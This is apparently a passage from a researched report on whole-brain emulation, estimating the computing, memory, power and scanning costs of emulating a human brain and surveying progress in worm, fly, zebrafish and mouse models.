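Both models leave out glia and the chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond. They also leave out long-term plasticity, so an emulation built this way could not form new memories. The estimates cover only running a finished model. Adjusting its parameters until it behaves like the recorded brain would take more computing, and nobody has reliably estimated how much.

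### From FLOP/s to chips

Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that the largest AI clusters could run a human brain emulation. Their example is Colossus, built by the AI company xAI, whose 100,000 H100s have a combined FP16 peak of about 10^20 FLOP/s, seven times what the five-compartment model needs.

The comparison overstates how fast H100s could run a brain simulation, because that peak comes from the chip's tensor cores, which only multiply blocks of numbers. Such a simulation mostly makes small, separate updates, which have to run on the chip's ordinary arithmetic units. Those reach about 6.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s in FP32, so the model would need about 210,000 H100s, twice as many as Colossus had.

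Memory traffic would be far worse. Suppose that the variables describing a synapse take up 16 bytes. Reading all of them at every step means moving

1.7 × 10^14 synapses × 16 bytes × 10,000 steps per second = 2.7 × 10^19 bytes per second.

An H100 reads 3.3 terabytes per second, so this would take about 8 million of them. Supercomputers have improved less at this kind of work than at arithmetic. Zanichelli and colleagues compare El Capitan with Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 and find that processing power grew 42,400-fold while memory capacity grew only 540-fold.

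### Updating synapses only when spikes arrive

Almost all of those updates are wasted. If a synapse receives one spike per second, 9,999 of its 10,000 updates in that second only record a gradual recovery. An event-driven simulation skips them. It stores the time of the last spike, and when the next one arrives, it works out in one step what has changed since. For the transmitter supply, the formula is

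R(t) = 1 − (1 − R₀) × e^(−t/τ)

Here R₀ is the share of the supply left just after the last spike, t is the time since then, and τ sets how fast the synapse recovers. The answer is exact, so skipping the steps in between does not reduce accuracy.

A synapse in the five-compartment model has three variables of this kind. Updating them all and passing on the signal takes about 100 FLOP per spike. The table assumes one spike per second at each synapse, so this comes to about 100 FLOP per second, compared with 80,000 FLOP per second for constant updates.

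| Part of the model | Update at every step, FLOP/s | Event-driven synapses, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 1.4 × 10^19 | 1.7 × 10^16 |
| Neurons | 3.0 × 10^17 | 3.0 × 10^17 |
| Total | 1.4 × 10^19 | 3.2 × 10^17 |

The total falls only 44-fold because the neurons still need constant updates. Their voltages change continuously, and no simple formula gives the value after a long gap. Neurons now account for 95% of the computation, so their level of detail affects the total much more than before. Modelling each neuron with 500 compartments would bring the total back to 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

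Real programs would save less than the formula suggests. The synapses that spikes reach are scattered across memory, so the arithmetic units have to wait for data, and many spikes have to travel between chips. Zanichelli and colleagues also warn that the savings shrink in dense networks with high firing rates, and that most GPU software still lacks event-driven functions. If these overheads and long-term learning doubled the total to about 6 × 10^17 FLOP/s, the arithmetic would need around 5,000 H100s, each running at 1.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s in FP16.

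### Memory sets the number of chips

Event-driven simulation reduces how often the computer reads a synapse, but the computer still has to store every one, and each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Long-term learning would roughly double the data per synapse, because the model also has to store recent activity and changes that are not yet permanent. Shorter number formats would save about a third. Deleting the weakest synapses would save more, since a few strong synapses have much larger effects than the many weak ones.

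| Assumptions | Memory | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bytes per synapse, no long-term learning | 2.7 petabytes | 34,000 |
| 32 bytes per synapse, with long-term learning | 5.4 petabytes | 68,000 |
| The same with shorter numbers | 3.6 petabytes | 45,000 |
| Shorter numbers, weakest half of synapses deleted | 1.8 petabytes | 23,000 |
| Shorter numbers, weakest three-quarters deleted | 0.9 petabytes | 11,000 |

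An emulation that can learn would thus take roughly 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, with 20,000 as a middle value. Every figure below 40,000 depends on the weakest assumption, that some synapses can be deleted. Nobody has shown that a detailed brain simulation still works properly after losing half its synapses. The deleted synapses might also hold part of what a person has learned, or be needed for future learning.

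Shorter numbers may also not work, because learning adds up many tiny changes that a format with few digits can round away. If the variables for learning stay in 32 bits, the memory rises to about 4.5 petabytes, which would fill about 56,000 H100s before any deletion. The number of synapses matters even more. With 10^15 synapses, the top of the usual range, an emulation would need about 270,000 H100s with shorter numbers and no deletions.

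The assumption of 16 bytes of storage per synapse is slightly low but reasonable compared with existing software. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) ran networks of simple neurons with 2.5 billion synapses on each 64-gigabyte GPU, and tested others 50% larger. That leaves 17 to 25 bytes per synapse for everything in memory. At those densities, 1.7 × 10^14 synapses would fill 45,000 to 67,000 of those GPUs.

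Memory speed could also become a problem again. Handling one spike at one synapse may mean moving 64 bytes. With half the synapses deleted and one spike per second at each of the rest, the traffic is 5 × 10^15 bytes per second. In theory, 20,000 H100s can move 6.6 × 10^16 bytes per second, but scattered reads might achieve only 10 to 30% of that. This is enough for one spike per second at each synapse, but might not be enough for three.

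If they do keep up, such a machine could run somewhat faster than a brain. Each of the 20,000 chips would hold 4.3 million neurons and could update them in about 11 microseconds, while each time step represents 100 microseconds of brain activity. But all the chips have to exchange spikes before starting the next step, and even a fast network takes about a microsecond to pass a message from one point to the next. Perhaps five times real time looks possible on paper, but a hundred times does not, because each step would have to finish in one microsecond.

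### Power and cost

At 700 watts each, the chips in the middle estimate would use

20,000 × 700 watts = 14 megawatts,

and 14 megawatts ÷ 20 watts = 700,000 brains. The range from 10,000 to 40,000 chips corresponds to 7 to 28 megawatts, or 350,000 to 1.4 million times the brain's power. Chips that spend much of their time waiting for memory would draw less than 700 watts. The rest of the data centre would add to the total, and could more than double it if GPUs account for only 40% of the power, as they typically do in AI data centres.

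A year of emulation would use about 123 gigawatt-hours for the chips alone, nearly three times the estimated energy for training a leading AI model. Renting the chips at $2 per H100 per hour would cost $40,000 an hour, 200 times the rate of a professional who charges $200 an hour. Electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour would account for only about $1,400 of the $40,000.

Newer accelerators would reduce the number of chips needed more than the total power. Nvidia's Rubin has 3.6 times as much memory as the H100, so about 5,600 Rubins could replace 20,000 H100s. At 2,300 watts each, they would still draw 13 megawatts. Most of Rubin's improvement is in tensor-core arithmetic, which an emulation barely uses. A machine designed for emulation would have much more memory per arithmetic unit and could probably use far less power.

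### Why copying the brain takes more than matching it

Carlsmith's middle estimate for matching the brain's abilities is 10^15 FLOP/s. The five-compartment model needs 14,000 times that if it updates every synapse at every step, and about 320 times that if its synapses are event-driven.

Much of the difference comes from having to calculate what happens physically in the brain. A neuron's membrane adds up incoming currents because charge collects on it. To simulate the neuron, a computer has to solve equations for the voltage and the state of the ion channels 10,000 times per second in each compartment. This takes 3.45 million FLOP per second for one neuron, or about 5 million FLOP per spike at 0.7 spikes per second.

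An emulation also has to reproduce the brain's inner workings, down to every cell and connection. A program that only has to match the brain's abilities might replace a large group of noisy neurons with a few variables. Since nobody knows which biological details matter, cautious builders of an emulation would include many that turn out to be unnecessary.

Once an emulation existed, engineers might be able to train smaller networks to imitate parts of it. Imitating its next few seconds of activity would probably be much easier than imitating how its memories and opinions change over years. To get training data for those long-term changes, they might have to run the full emulation for years.

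### The largest simulations so far

Memory has long limited brain simulations. In JARA's *Ready for Exascale*, Markus Diesmann, a neuroscientist at Germany's Jülich research centre, says that since 2014 his team's software has been able to simulate about 1% of the human brain's neurons with all their connections. Doing so took the entire main memory of some of the largest supercomputers of the time.

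Several teams have since gone much further. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du et al., 2022) describes a model with as many neurons as a human brain. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu et al., 2026) reports a run with twice as many synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, and gives figures for a 2025 simulation of the mouse cortex on Japan's Fugaku. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2021 simulation of the human cerebellum on Fugaku's predecessor, the K computer.

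| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision areas of macaque cortex, Golosio and colleagues | 4.1 million | 24 billion | 32 GPUs | 15 times slower than real time |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku | 9 million | 26 billion | 145,728 nodes | 7.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s |
| Human cerebellum on the K computer | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | 82,944 nodes | 578 times slower than real time |
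| Human-scale model, Lu and colleagues | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 times slower than real time |
| CerebroSim, Feng and colleagues | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 nodes | 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s |

A node is one of the separate computers that make up a supercomputer. A speed in FLOP/s is the number of floating-point operations the machine performed per second, so it doesn't measure how long the machine took to simulate a second of brain activity.

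Lu and colleagues based their model on scans of a member of their team. The scans showed the amount of grey matter in each small block of the brain and the likely connections between blocks, and the program generated individual synapses at random to match these data. The model used simple integrate-and-fire neurons. Lu and colleagues say they left out the time signals take to travel, many kinds of receptors and ion channels, and the changes in synapses that produce learning. The model also averaged at most about 1,000 synapses per neuron, while a real neuron can have 10,000.

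Simulating one second took 65 seconds when the neurons fired about 7 times per second, and 119 seconds when they fired 30 times per second. The running time less than doubled, although firing rose more than fourfold. Extending a straight line through these figures suggests that one second of a nearly silent brain would still take about 50 seconds to simulate, so event-driven synapses alone would not bring this program to real time. The results were also not very precise, with voltages off by about 5% after one simulated second. The program used time steps of one millisecond, ten times longer than those in the five-compartment estimate.

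The 14,012 GPUs had 16 gigabytes of memory each, or 224 terabytes in total, which is less than 5 bytes per synapse. According to Golosio and colleagues, the program doesn't store information about individual synapses. An emulation must store this information, because the particular strengths of its synapses make it a copy of one brain.

The software behind CerebroSim saves memory in a similar way. Its synapses never change and have random targets and strengths, so the program can recreate them from a short formula each time a neuron fires. In a test on just under 1% of the brain's regions, this and better indexing cut memory use to 22% of its previous level. The method can't work for a real brain's synapses, which reflect a lifetime of learning and follow no such formula. Feng and colleagues left out plasticity because they thought there was too little biological evidence to model it reliably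 across the whole brain.

CerebroSim also shows that a brain simulation can use very little of a supercomputer's peak speed. The program sustained about 1% of its nodes' combined peak of 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, partly because spikes travel between processes in small messages. These averaged only 357 bytes, while networks work best with several thousand bytes at a time. Feng and colleagues reduced this problem by using the time a signal takes to travel along an axon. During that delay, the program can bundle spikes together and send them while other calculations continue. This made the whole program 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as a version with standard communication.

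The estimate of 20,000 H100s assumes much better use of the hardware. To supply 6 × 10^17 FLOP/s, the chips would have to run at about 23% of the peak speed of their ordinary arithmetic units. At only 1%, the emulation would run more than 20 times slower than a brain. LineShine's peak may include matrix circuits that a brain simulation hardly uses, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable. Still, no run in the table with a known speed comes close to real time, including the one with only 32 GPUs.

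The mouse simulation, which modeled neurons in more detail, used about 8 × 10^8 FLOP/s per neuron, nearly 3,000 times as much as CerebroSim. With the same number of neurons per node, simulating a human brain would take about 1.4 billion nodes. Better software would reduce that number, but not by enough to fit such a model on any existing machine.

Larger runs with simple neurons are more likely in the near future. Golosio and colleagues estimate that Europe's JUPITER supercomputer could hold 20 billion neurons and 10^14 synapses, about the size of the human cortex. Futurism's *Computer Brain* reported this as showing that such a network could run on JUPITER. The paper's largest simulation used 1,024 GPUs, or about 230 million neurons at the number per GPU it gives. For bigger networks, the team had a few processors build their share of the network as if the rest of the machine were there,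 and measured the memory and time this took. This is good evidence that the network would fit, but the test didn't simulate any brain activity.

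## How far have attempts to emulate a brain got?

Nobody has yet built a faithful emulation of any brain, even that of a worm with about 300 neurons. The most complete model covers nearly all the neurons in a fruit fly's brain and correctly predicts how some of its circuits respond, but it can't learn. Nobody has a complete wiring map of a mouse or human brain to start from.

Besides a computer, an emulation needs a scan of the brain's wiring and a set of rules for how its neurons behave. The rules must cover how a neuron responds to incoming signals and how its synapses change with experience. Scanning has advanced quickly since Sandberg and Bostrom wrote their roadmap in 2008. Researchers know much less about the rules, especially those for learning.

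### Electron microscopy

The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres wide, and the gap at a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres. Ordinary light microscopes can't separate details less than about 250 nanometres apart. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, tracing the wiring requires images with voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 10 to 20 nanometres across.

Electron microscopes can produce such images, but the process destroys the brain:

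1. Technicians preserve the brain with chemicals, remove it and stain it with heavy metals such as osmium, which make the cells' membranes visible.
2. A machine cuts the tissue into slices 30 to 100 nanometres thick. Some microscopes instead image the surface of a block, remove a thin layer and image the new surface.
3. The microscope scans each slice with beams of electrons.
4. Software lines up the images and follows each neuron from slice to slice.
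5. People proofread the result. They reconnect neurons that the software has broken up and separate those it has wrongly merged.

A single tracing mistake can attach the far end of an axon to the wrong cell, and an axon one millimetre long crosses 50,000 slices if each is 20 nanometres thick.

The fastest machines use 91 beams at once and record up to 200 million voxels per second in continuous use. A mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres contains 5 × 10^17 voxels of 10 nanometres, so one machine would need

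5 × 10^17 ÷ (2 × 10^8 per second) = 2.5 × 10^9 seconds, or about 80 years.

Twenty machines could finish in four years. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger.

Electron microscope images also contain little chemical information. They don't show which receptors are at a synapse or which ion channels are in a membrane, both of which affect how a neuron responds.

### Expansion microscopy

Expansion microscopy enlarges tissue so that a light microscope can see finer detail. Technicians soak preserved tissue in the ingredients of a gel, which sets throughout the sample and holds its proteins in place. They loosen the tissue chemically and add water, and the gel swells evenly in all directions. They can repeat the process with a second gel. If the tissue grows 16-fold in each direction, details 16 nanometres apart end up about 250 nanometres apart, which is far enough for a light microscope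 to separate them.

In 2025 Tavakoli and colleagues used a method of this kind, called LICONN, to trace neurons in mouse cortex. With a standard microscope, they achieved a resolution of about 20 nanometres sideways and 50 in depth. They also marked particular proteins in the same sample with fluorescent antibodies. This allowed them to tell excitatory synapses from inhibitory ones and to find electrical synapses, which are hard to identify in electron microscope images.

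Imaging 0.001 cubic millimetres with LICONN took 6.5 hours. Another expansion system, ExA-SPIM, records voxels 56 times faster, but its resolution is too low to trace every neuron. The table shows how long one microscope would take with each method, and with a hypothetical combination of LICONN's samples and ExA-SPIM's speed.

| Method | Mouse brain | Human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy, 91 beams | 80 years | 190,000 years |
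| LICONN | 370 years | 890,000 years |
| LICONN samples at ExA-SPIM's speed | 7 years | 16,000 years |

A set of 16,000 ExA-SPIM microscopes could image a human brain in a year. Each costs at most about $250,000, so the set would cost at most about $4 billion. That excludes staff, chemicals and repeated rounds of staining, and it assumes a combination that nobody has demonstrated. The job would take about 38,000 electron microscopes if each lasted five years. Zanichelli and colleagues put the price of one electron microscope at $0.5 million to $10 million, with similar maintenance costs, so the total would be roughly $40 billion to $800 billion.

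### The cost of tracing neurons

Tracing neurons has usually cost more than imaging them. The original worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, from preparing the samples to proofreading, compared with about $100 for recent work on larval zebrafish. In an early project on the adult fruit fly, published in 2018, tracing one neuron took 11.2 hours on average. Software did most of the tracing for the complete map of 2024, so proofreading its roughly 140,000 neurons took 33 person-years, or less than half an hour each.

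Mouse neurons are larger and have more complicated branches. Zanichelli and colleagues report that correcting just the nearby part of one pyramidal cell's axon takes about 40 hours, or $400 with outsourced proofreaders at $10 an hour. Schons estimates in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that the full cost is over $1,000 per mouse neuron, which would be more than $70 billion for all 70 million.

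The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, gave a lower estimate in 2023, which Schons reports in *Building Brains on a Computer*. It put the cost of a complete map of a mouse brain at $200 million to $300 million for imaging and $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading. The proofreading would cost $100 to $300 per neuron. About three-quarters of a mouse's neurons are in the cerebellum, where most cells are small, so costs based on large cells in the cortex are probably too high for the whole brain.

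Better software could quickly lower the cost of proofreading. In 2025 Michał Januszewski and colleagues reported that an AI system called PATHFINDER made proofreading 84 times faster on high-quality images. If that speedup held for a whole mouse brain, the Wellcome Trust's estimate for proofreading would fall to between $80 million and $250 million, about the same as the cost of imaging.

A whole human brain would still be far out of reach. The largest human sample imaged finely enough to trace its neurons is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, removed during surgery for epilepsy. Reviewers spent over 3.5 hours correcting each neuron, and the first release included only 104 corrected cells out of about 16,000. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would take about 300 billion hours. Even an 84-fold improvement would leave 3.6 billion hours, or about 1.8 million working years. Tracing a human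 brain for $10 billion would require cutting the cost to about 12 cents per neuron.

The images would also fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (1 zettabyte is 10^21 bytes), a large share of the world's estimated 16 zettabytes of digital storage in 2025. Compression can already shrink such images 128-fold without spoiling the tracing, which would reduce the total to about 20 exabytes (2 × 10^19 bytes).

### Recording activity

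A wiring map doesn't specify how strongly one neuron affects another, or when it fires. To find out, researchers need recordings from living animals. The most common method for recording large groups of neurons is calcium imaging. Researchers alter an animal's genes so that its neurons glow when calcium enters them, as it does when they are active. The glow changes slowly, and cameras usually capture the whole group only 1 to 30 times per second, so the method misses many individual spikes. Electrodes record every spike, but from a few thousand neurons at most.

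Schons estimates that the best single-cell recordings cover about 80% of the neurons in a larval zebrafish, 50% in the worm, 2% in a mouse and 1% in a fruit fly. In humans the share is close to zero.

Two neurons that are active together may both be responding to a third, so recording their activity isn't enough to show whether one affects the other. Researchers can test this with optogenetics, in which they make chosen neurons sensitive to light and then switch them on or off. Testing every pair of neurons in a fly would take about 2 × 10^10 experiments. Dean Pospisil and colleagues proposed using the wiring map to choose the pairs. About 0.01% of pairs share a synapse, so if unconnected neurons have little direct effect on each other, that leaves about 2 million pairs to test.

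### The worm

John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published the neural wiring of *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, in 1986 after about 15 years of work. Their computer was too weak to help much, so they printed the images and traced the neurons with coloured pens. The map combined data from several worms and had about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 electrical ones.

OpenWorm, a project that volunteers and scientists started in 2011, produced a simulated worm that could crawl. Signals passed from its neurons to its body, but not back. BAAIWorm, which Chinese researchers introduced in 2024, added feedback from the body to the neurons. It models 136 of the worm's roughly 300 neurons in detail, with 14 types of ion channel, and its virtual body moves towards a chemical attractant in a realistic zigzag.

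BAAIWorm's builders checked five of its neurons against electrical recordings, its movements against those of real worms, and the correlations between its neurons against calcium imaging. The mean squared error for the correlations was 0.076, which means a typical error of about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. The builders had adjusted the synapses to reproduce the recorded activity, which makes this match weaker evidence that the model is accurate. Removing the synapses disrupted the model's forward movement, so its behaviour does depend on them. But the model reproduces only one behaviour and can't learn, while a real worm can learn to approach a smell that it associates with food.

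The worm has few neurons, but its wiring may be an unusually poor guide to its behaviour. Francesco Randi and colleagues activated neurons one at a time and measured the effect on others, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often took different routes from those expected from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that reach other cells without crossing a synapse. Many of the worm's neurons don't spike, and up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age. The lack of a convincing digital worm after decades therefore doesn't prove that models based on wiring will fail in other animals.

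### The fruit fly

The FlyWire project's 2024 map of a female fly's brain contains about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a working model of over 127,000 neurons. The report by Zanichelli and colleagues, which Shiu co-wrote, describes the model in detail.

The model uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. The strength of each connection depends on its number of synapses, and whether it excites or inhibits depends on which transmitter the sending cell probably uses. Shiu and colleagues took the neurons' electrical properties from earlier work and fitted only one number, which scales the strength of every synapse. They chose it so that when the fly's sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times per second, MN9, a neuron that helps extend the mouthparts, would fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

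The researchers then activated or silenced neurons in the model and compared the results with those from real flies, using calcium imaging, genetic silencing and optogenetics. The model was right in 91% of 164 comparisons. It also predicted that a little-known group of taste neurons inhibits feeding, which experiments confirmed. The researchers fitted only one number in the model, which left little room to tune it to match the flies, so the results are good evidence that wiring alone determines a lot about how these circuits work.

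The tests mostly concerned the circuits for feeding and antenna grooming, which researchers already understood well. The model is silent until someone activates its sensory neurons, while a living brain is always active. It leaves out electrical synapses, learning and most effects of chemicals such as dopamine. Zanichelli and colleagues note that nobody has yet simulated a whole fly brain with normal background activity in every neuron.

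### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, released a video of a virtual fly that walks to food, stops to clean itself and eats. The Decoder covered it in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The company's own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes something more modest, a combination of published parts: Shiu's brain model, a model of the fly's motion vision, and NeuroMechFly, a virtual body with 87 joints.

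The brain and body exchange information every 15 milliseconds:

1. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons. Sugar on a leg activates taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
2. The brain model calculates how its neurons respond.
3. The program reads a few of the neurons that carry commands out of the brain. Two of them control steering, one type controls forward speed, and MN9 controls feeding.
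4. Software that has learned to imitate real flies converts these commands into movements, which change what the fly senses next.

The team chose by hand how strongly each neuron's activity would affect the body. A real fly has over 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the rest of the body, but the model uses only a handful. Eon calls the signals from the visual model somewhat "decorative", because they barely influence behaviour. The company also says the simulated fly doesn't prove that structure alone is enough to reproduce everything a real fly does.

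Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, tested how much a walking virtual fly proves. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Brunton's team connected a worm's wiring to a virtual fly's body. The team used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, to train a network that translated the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The fly walked even with a worm's wiring. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, said that any random network connected to NeuroMechFly in the way Eon did it might also make the fly walk.

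The Transmitter reports that Eon also used reinforcement learning, while Eon says its software learned by imitation. Either way, the leg coordination came from training outside the brain model, so the walking isn't evidence that the model is accurate. The links from sugar to feeding and from dust to grooming do depend on the wiring, but Shiu's team had already demonstrated both without a body. Benjamin Cowley, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, suggested a useful control, which is to give the fly a randomly connected brain and see whether it does the same things. Eon's account doesn't include that test. Shiu accepted that the fly isn't a full copy and suggested calling it a "digital twin" or an embodied model.

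New maps could replace some of the trained software. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes a complete map of a male fly's central nervous system, released in 2025. It has over 166,000 neurons of 11,691 types and includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord. The cord's roughly 33,000 neurons include the motor neurons and local circuits that move the legs and wings. Eon's model leaves these out. Another map of the whole nervous system appeared in June 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, it challenges the idea that the brain controls behaviour centrally. If the brain doesn't, a model of the brain alone lacks much of what produces a fly's behaviour.

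### Larval zebrafish

A young zebrafish has about 100,000 neurons, fewer than a fly. Its brain is nearly transparent, so a microscope can record activity across most of it simultaneously, though only about once per second. Researchers have imaged several whole zebrafish brains finely enough to see synapses, but as of late 2025 they were still correcting errors in the wiring maps.

The best recordings so far are in ZAPBench, a public test of how well models can predict brain activity. It covers over 70,000 neurons in one fish, recorded for about two hours while the fish saw moving patterns, flashes and other images. A gel held its head still, but its attempts to swim changed what it saw. Modellers train a program on part of the recording and then test how well it predicts later activity, including activity during a type of experiment left out of the training data.

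One team trained a neural network directly on the three-dimensional video of the fish's brain. Given only a short stretch of past activity, it beat models that use each neuron's separate record, but it had little advantage with a longer stretch. Predictions became less reliable further into the future, and training on two other fish didn't help. None of these programs uses the fish's wiring, so they aren't emulations. But the team is also mapping the wiring of the same fish's brain, which will let researchers test whether it improves predictions.

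A smaller study gives some reason to expect that it will. Ashwin Vishwanathan and colleagues mapped about 3,000 neurons and 75,000 synapses in one fish's brainstem, in circuits that hold the eyes steady. They built a very simple model from the wiring, and it predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position in 20 other fish. This is a success for a model based on structure, but the model covers only about 3% of the brain's neurons and one simple task.

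### The mouse

Researchers have mapped about 0.2% of a mouse's brain in detail. The MICrONS project imaged a cubic millimetre of visual cortex that contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The team had first recorded the activity of some 75,000 neurons in the same mouse for nearly 20 hours, so the data link wiring to activity. By early 2025, people had corrected the tracing of only about 1,700 axons. Projects under way aim to map up to 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3% of the brain.

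In 2020 Yazan Billeh and colleagues at the Allen Institute, a research centre in Seattle, modelled a small column of the mouse's visual cortex. They represented 52,000 neurons in detail and surrounded them with 179,000 simpler ones. Without a complete wiring map, they estimated the connections from many experiments and adjusted them until the model's firing matched recordings. Separate experiments confirmed some of the model's predictions about the cortex's wiring. But a later study found that the model was wrong about the pattern of electric currents across the cortex's layers. Researchers improved the match by changing the connection strengths and adding feedback from other areas.

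That outcome shows the risk of fitting a model to one kind of data. Different combinations of synapses can produce the same firing rates, so a model can match the recordings even if its synapses differ from the brain's.

Microscopes can resolve single cells only in about the top 1 to 1.5 millimetres of a living mouse brain, because tissue scatters light. Schons thinks that recording a whole mouse brain may not be possible until late this century, if ever. Modellers would therefore have to predict what most neurons do from their structure and chemistry. They hope to learn how to do this in flies and fish, where they can check their predictions.

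### The Blue Brain and Human Brain Projects

One of the most famous attempts is the Blue Brain Project, which Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Switzerland, launched in 2005 to build a digital rodent brain. He hoped to move on to humans. According to Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, he promised in a 2009 lecture that a human brain would be simulated within ten years.

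The European Union began funding the related Human Brain Project in 2013, with a budget of roughly €1 billion over a decade. In Scientific American's *A Countdown to a Digital Simulation of Every Last Neuron*, Markram had described its eventual goal as a "unified working model of the brain", accurate from the whole organ down to its molecules. The project ended in 2023 without producing one, but it left useful data and software, including EBRAINS, an online research platform.

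Blue Brain's most advanced published model covers 36 cubic millimetres of a young rat's cortex, with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. The team had no wiring map of this tissue, so they placed digital neurons of 60 shapes at realistic densities, added possible synapses wherever an axon passed close to another cell, and then deleted most of them to match measured numbers. Where data on young rats were missing, they used data from mice and adult rats.

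The model's background activity resembled that of a living cortex. The model also responded realistically when the team simulated the movement of a whisker, and it reproduced the effects of switching off some neurons with light. But the whisker test relied on data from a different part of the cortex than the one modelled, and the team had also used some of the experiments to adjust the model.

The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that the method produces only "possible connectomes", which resemble a real brain statistically. By the standard in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, such a model can't be a copy of any particular brain, however detailed its neurons are. Blue Brain produced a useful tool for studying the cortex, but its model had detailed cells without the wiring that an emulation needs.

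### Why most models can't learn

Most brain models keep their synapses at fixed strengths. A wiring map is made from a dead brain, so it shows the synapses at a single moment. Their size and number roughly indicate how strong each connection was, but not how it would have changed later. A model with fixed synapses may still reproduce a reflex that lasts a few seconds.

Synapses change at very different speeds. Within seconds, a busy synapse can run low on transmitter, and some models, including Blue Brain's, reproduce this. Over minutes or hours, existing synapses grow stronger or weaker. Over days or weeks, neurons form new connections and lose old ones. The slower changes matter most for memory and are the hardest to model.

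To work out a rule for how a synapse changes, a researcher would want to know its initial state, the signals it received, the chemicals around it, and its state hours later. Current methods can't provide all of this for the same synapses in a living brain. Electron and expansion microscopy show synapses clearly, but they destroy the tissue, so they can't show the same synapse twice. Calcium imaging can record activity in a living brain, but it doesn't measure the strength of synapses. Researchers can measure individual synapses repeatedly in slices of tissue or in a dish, but they usually stimulate them with artificial patterns. A rule that fits those patterns may not hold in an animal that is moving, sleeping or hungry.

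Researchers could instead map the brains of trained and untrained animals and look for differences. But even genetically identical worms differ in much of their wiring, so a small effect of training would be hard to find without mapping many animals.

Learning also depends on more than spikes. A larval zebrafish's brain has to make new proteins for the fish to learn to ignore a harmless stimulus for a long time. Chemicals such as dopamine also affect which synapses change. Scientists have working sensors for only 12 to 15 such chemicals, but the zebrafish brain contains over 100 neuropeptides, small proteins that neurons use as signals.

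Mistakes in a learning rule could be more harmful than mistakes in how a neuron fires. An error in one spike may soon fade, but an error in learning changes the synapses, and later changes build on it. A model could therefore behave well for a minute and badly after a week. Recordings usually last only minutes or hours, so researchers have little data for detecting this problem.

### Models that predict brain activity

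Some of the most successful brain models predict neural activity without copying the brain's wiring. In 2025 Eric Wang and colleagues trained a neural network on recordings of mouse visual cortex to predict how neurons would respond to new videos. They trained a shared core network on data from eight mice, then adapted it to new mice with much less training. The network predicted activity well, but its internal connections didn't match those in a mouse's brain.

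In November 2026 Stanford University announced a much larger project of this type for humans, the Stanford Digital Brain Project. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), Stanford plans to scan the brains of roughly 100 people over five years, for about 140 hours each, and train an AI model on the resulting 14,000 or so hours of scans. Private donors are funding the work, and Stanford hasn't disclosed the amount.

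The project will use functional MRI and magnetoencephalography, which measures magnetic fields outside the head. Neither method can pick out single neurons across the brain. A cubic millimetre of human cortex contains many thousands of neurons, and a scan that divides the brain into blocks of that size gives one value for all of them. The resulting model could help predict how brain areas respond to a picture or a drug, but it couldn't recover the synapses that store a person's memories. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, it would be a simulation, despite the name "digital twin".

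Predicting even a worm's neural activity also takes a lot of data. Quilee Simeon and colleagues trained networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict activity for up to about 20 seconds. Errors fell steadily with more data, and on that trend, predicting about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Knowing the wiring could reduce the data needed, because a model wouldn't have to learn which neurons can affect each other.

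Cowley and colleagues recorded the courtship of 459 pairs of flies, silencing one of 23 types of visual neuron in some of the males. They then trained a network to predict the males' behaviour, with one unit for each type of neuron, and switched off the matching unit whenever they trained it on data from a male with silenced neurons. Although they trained the network only on behaviour, its units' activity had a correlation of 0.35 with that of real neurons. The match is modest, but it suggests that experiments which disturb the brain can bring a predictive model closer to the brain's real mechanisms.

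### When could an emulation exist?

In May 2026 the Allen Institute reported an estimate that scientists could fully emulate the brains of larval zebrafish and fruit flies between 2029 and 2034. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) says that scientists could emulate brains with under a million neurons within the decade, and that such a project would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. These estimates assume that researchers can collect wiring, activity and chemical data together, and that someone will fund the work. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

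Whether those dates are realistic depends on what counts as an emulation. A fly model that uses the complete wiring, has normal background activity and controls several behaviours seems plausible by 2034. Zanichelli and colleagues require more, including neurons with several compartments, interacting chemical signals, and synapses that grow and disappear. Three to eight years looks optimistic for that, because nobody yet has a good way to measure the rules of learning across a whole brain.

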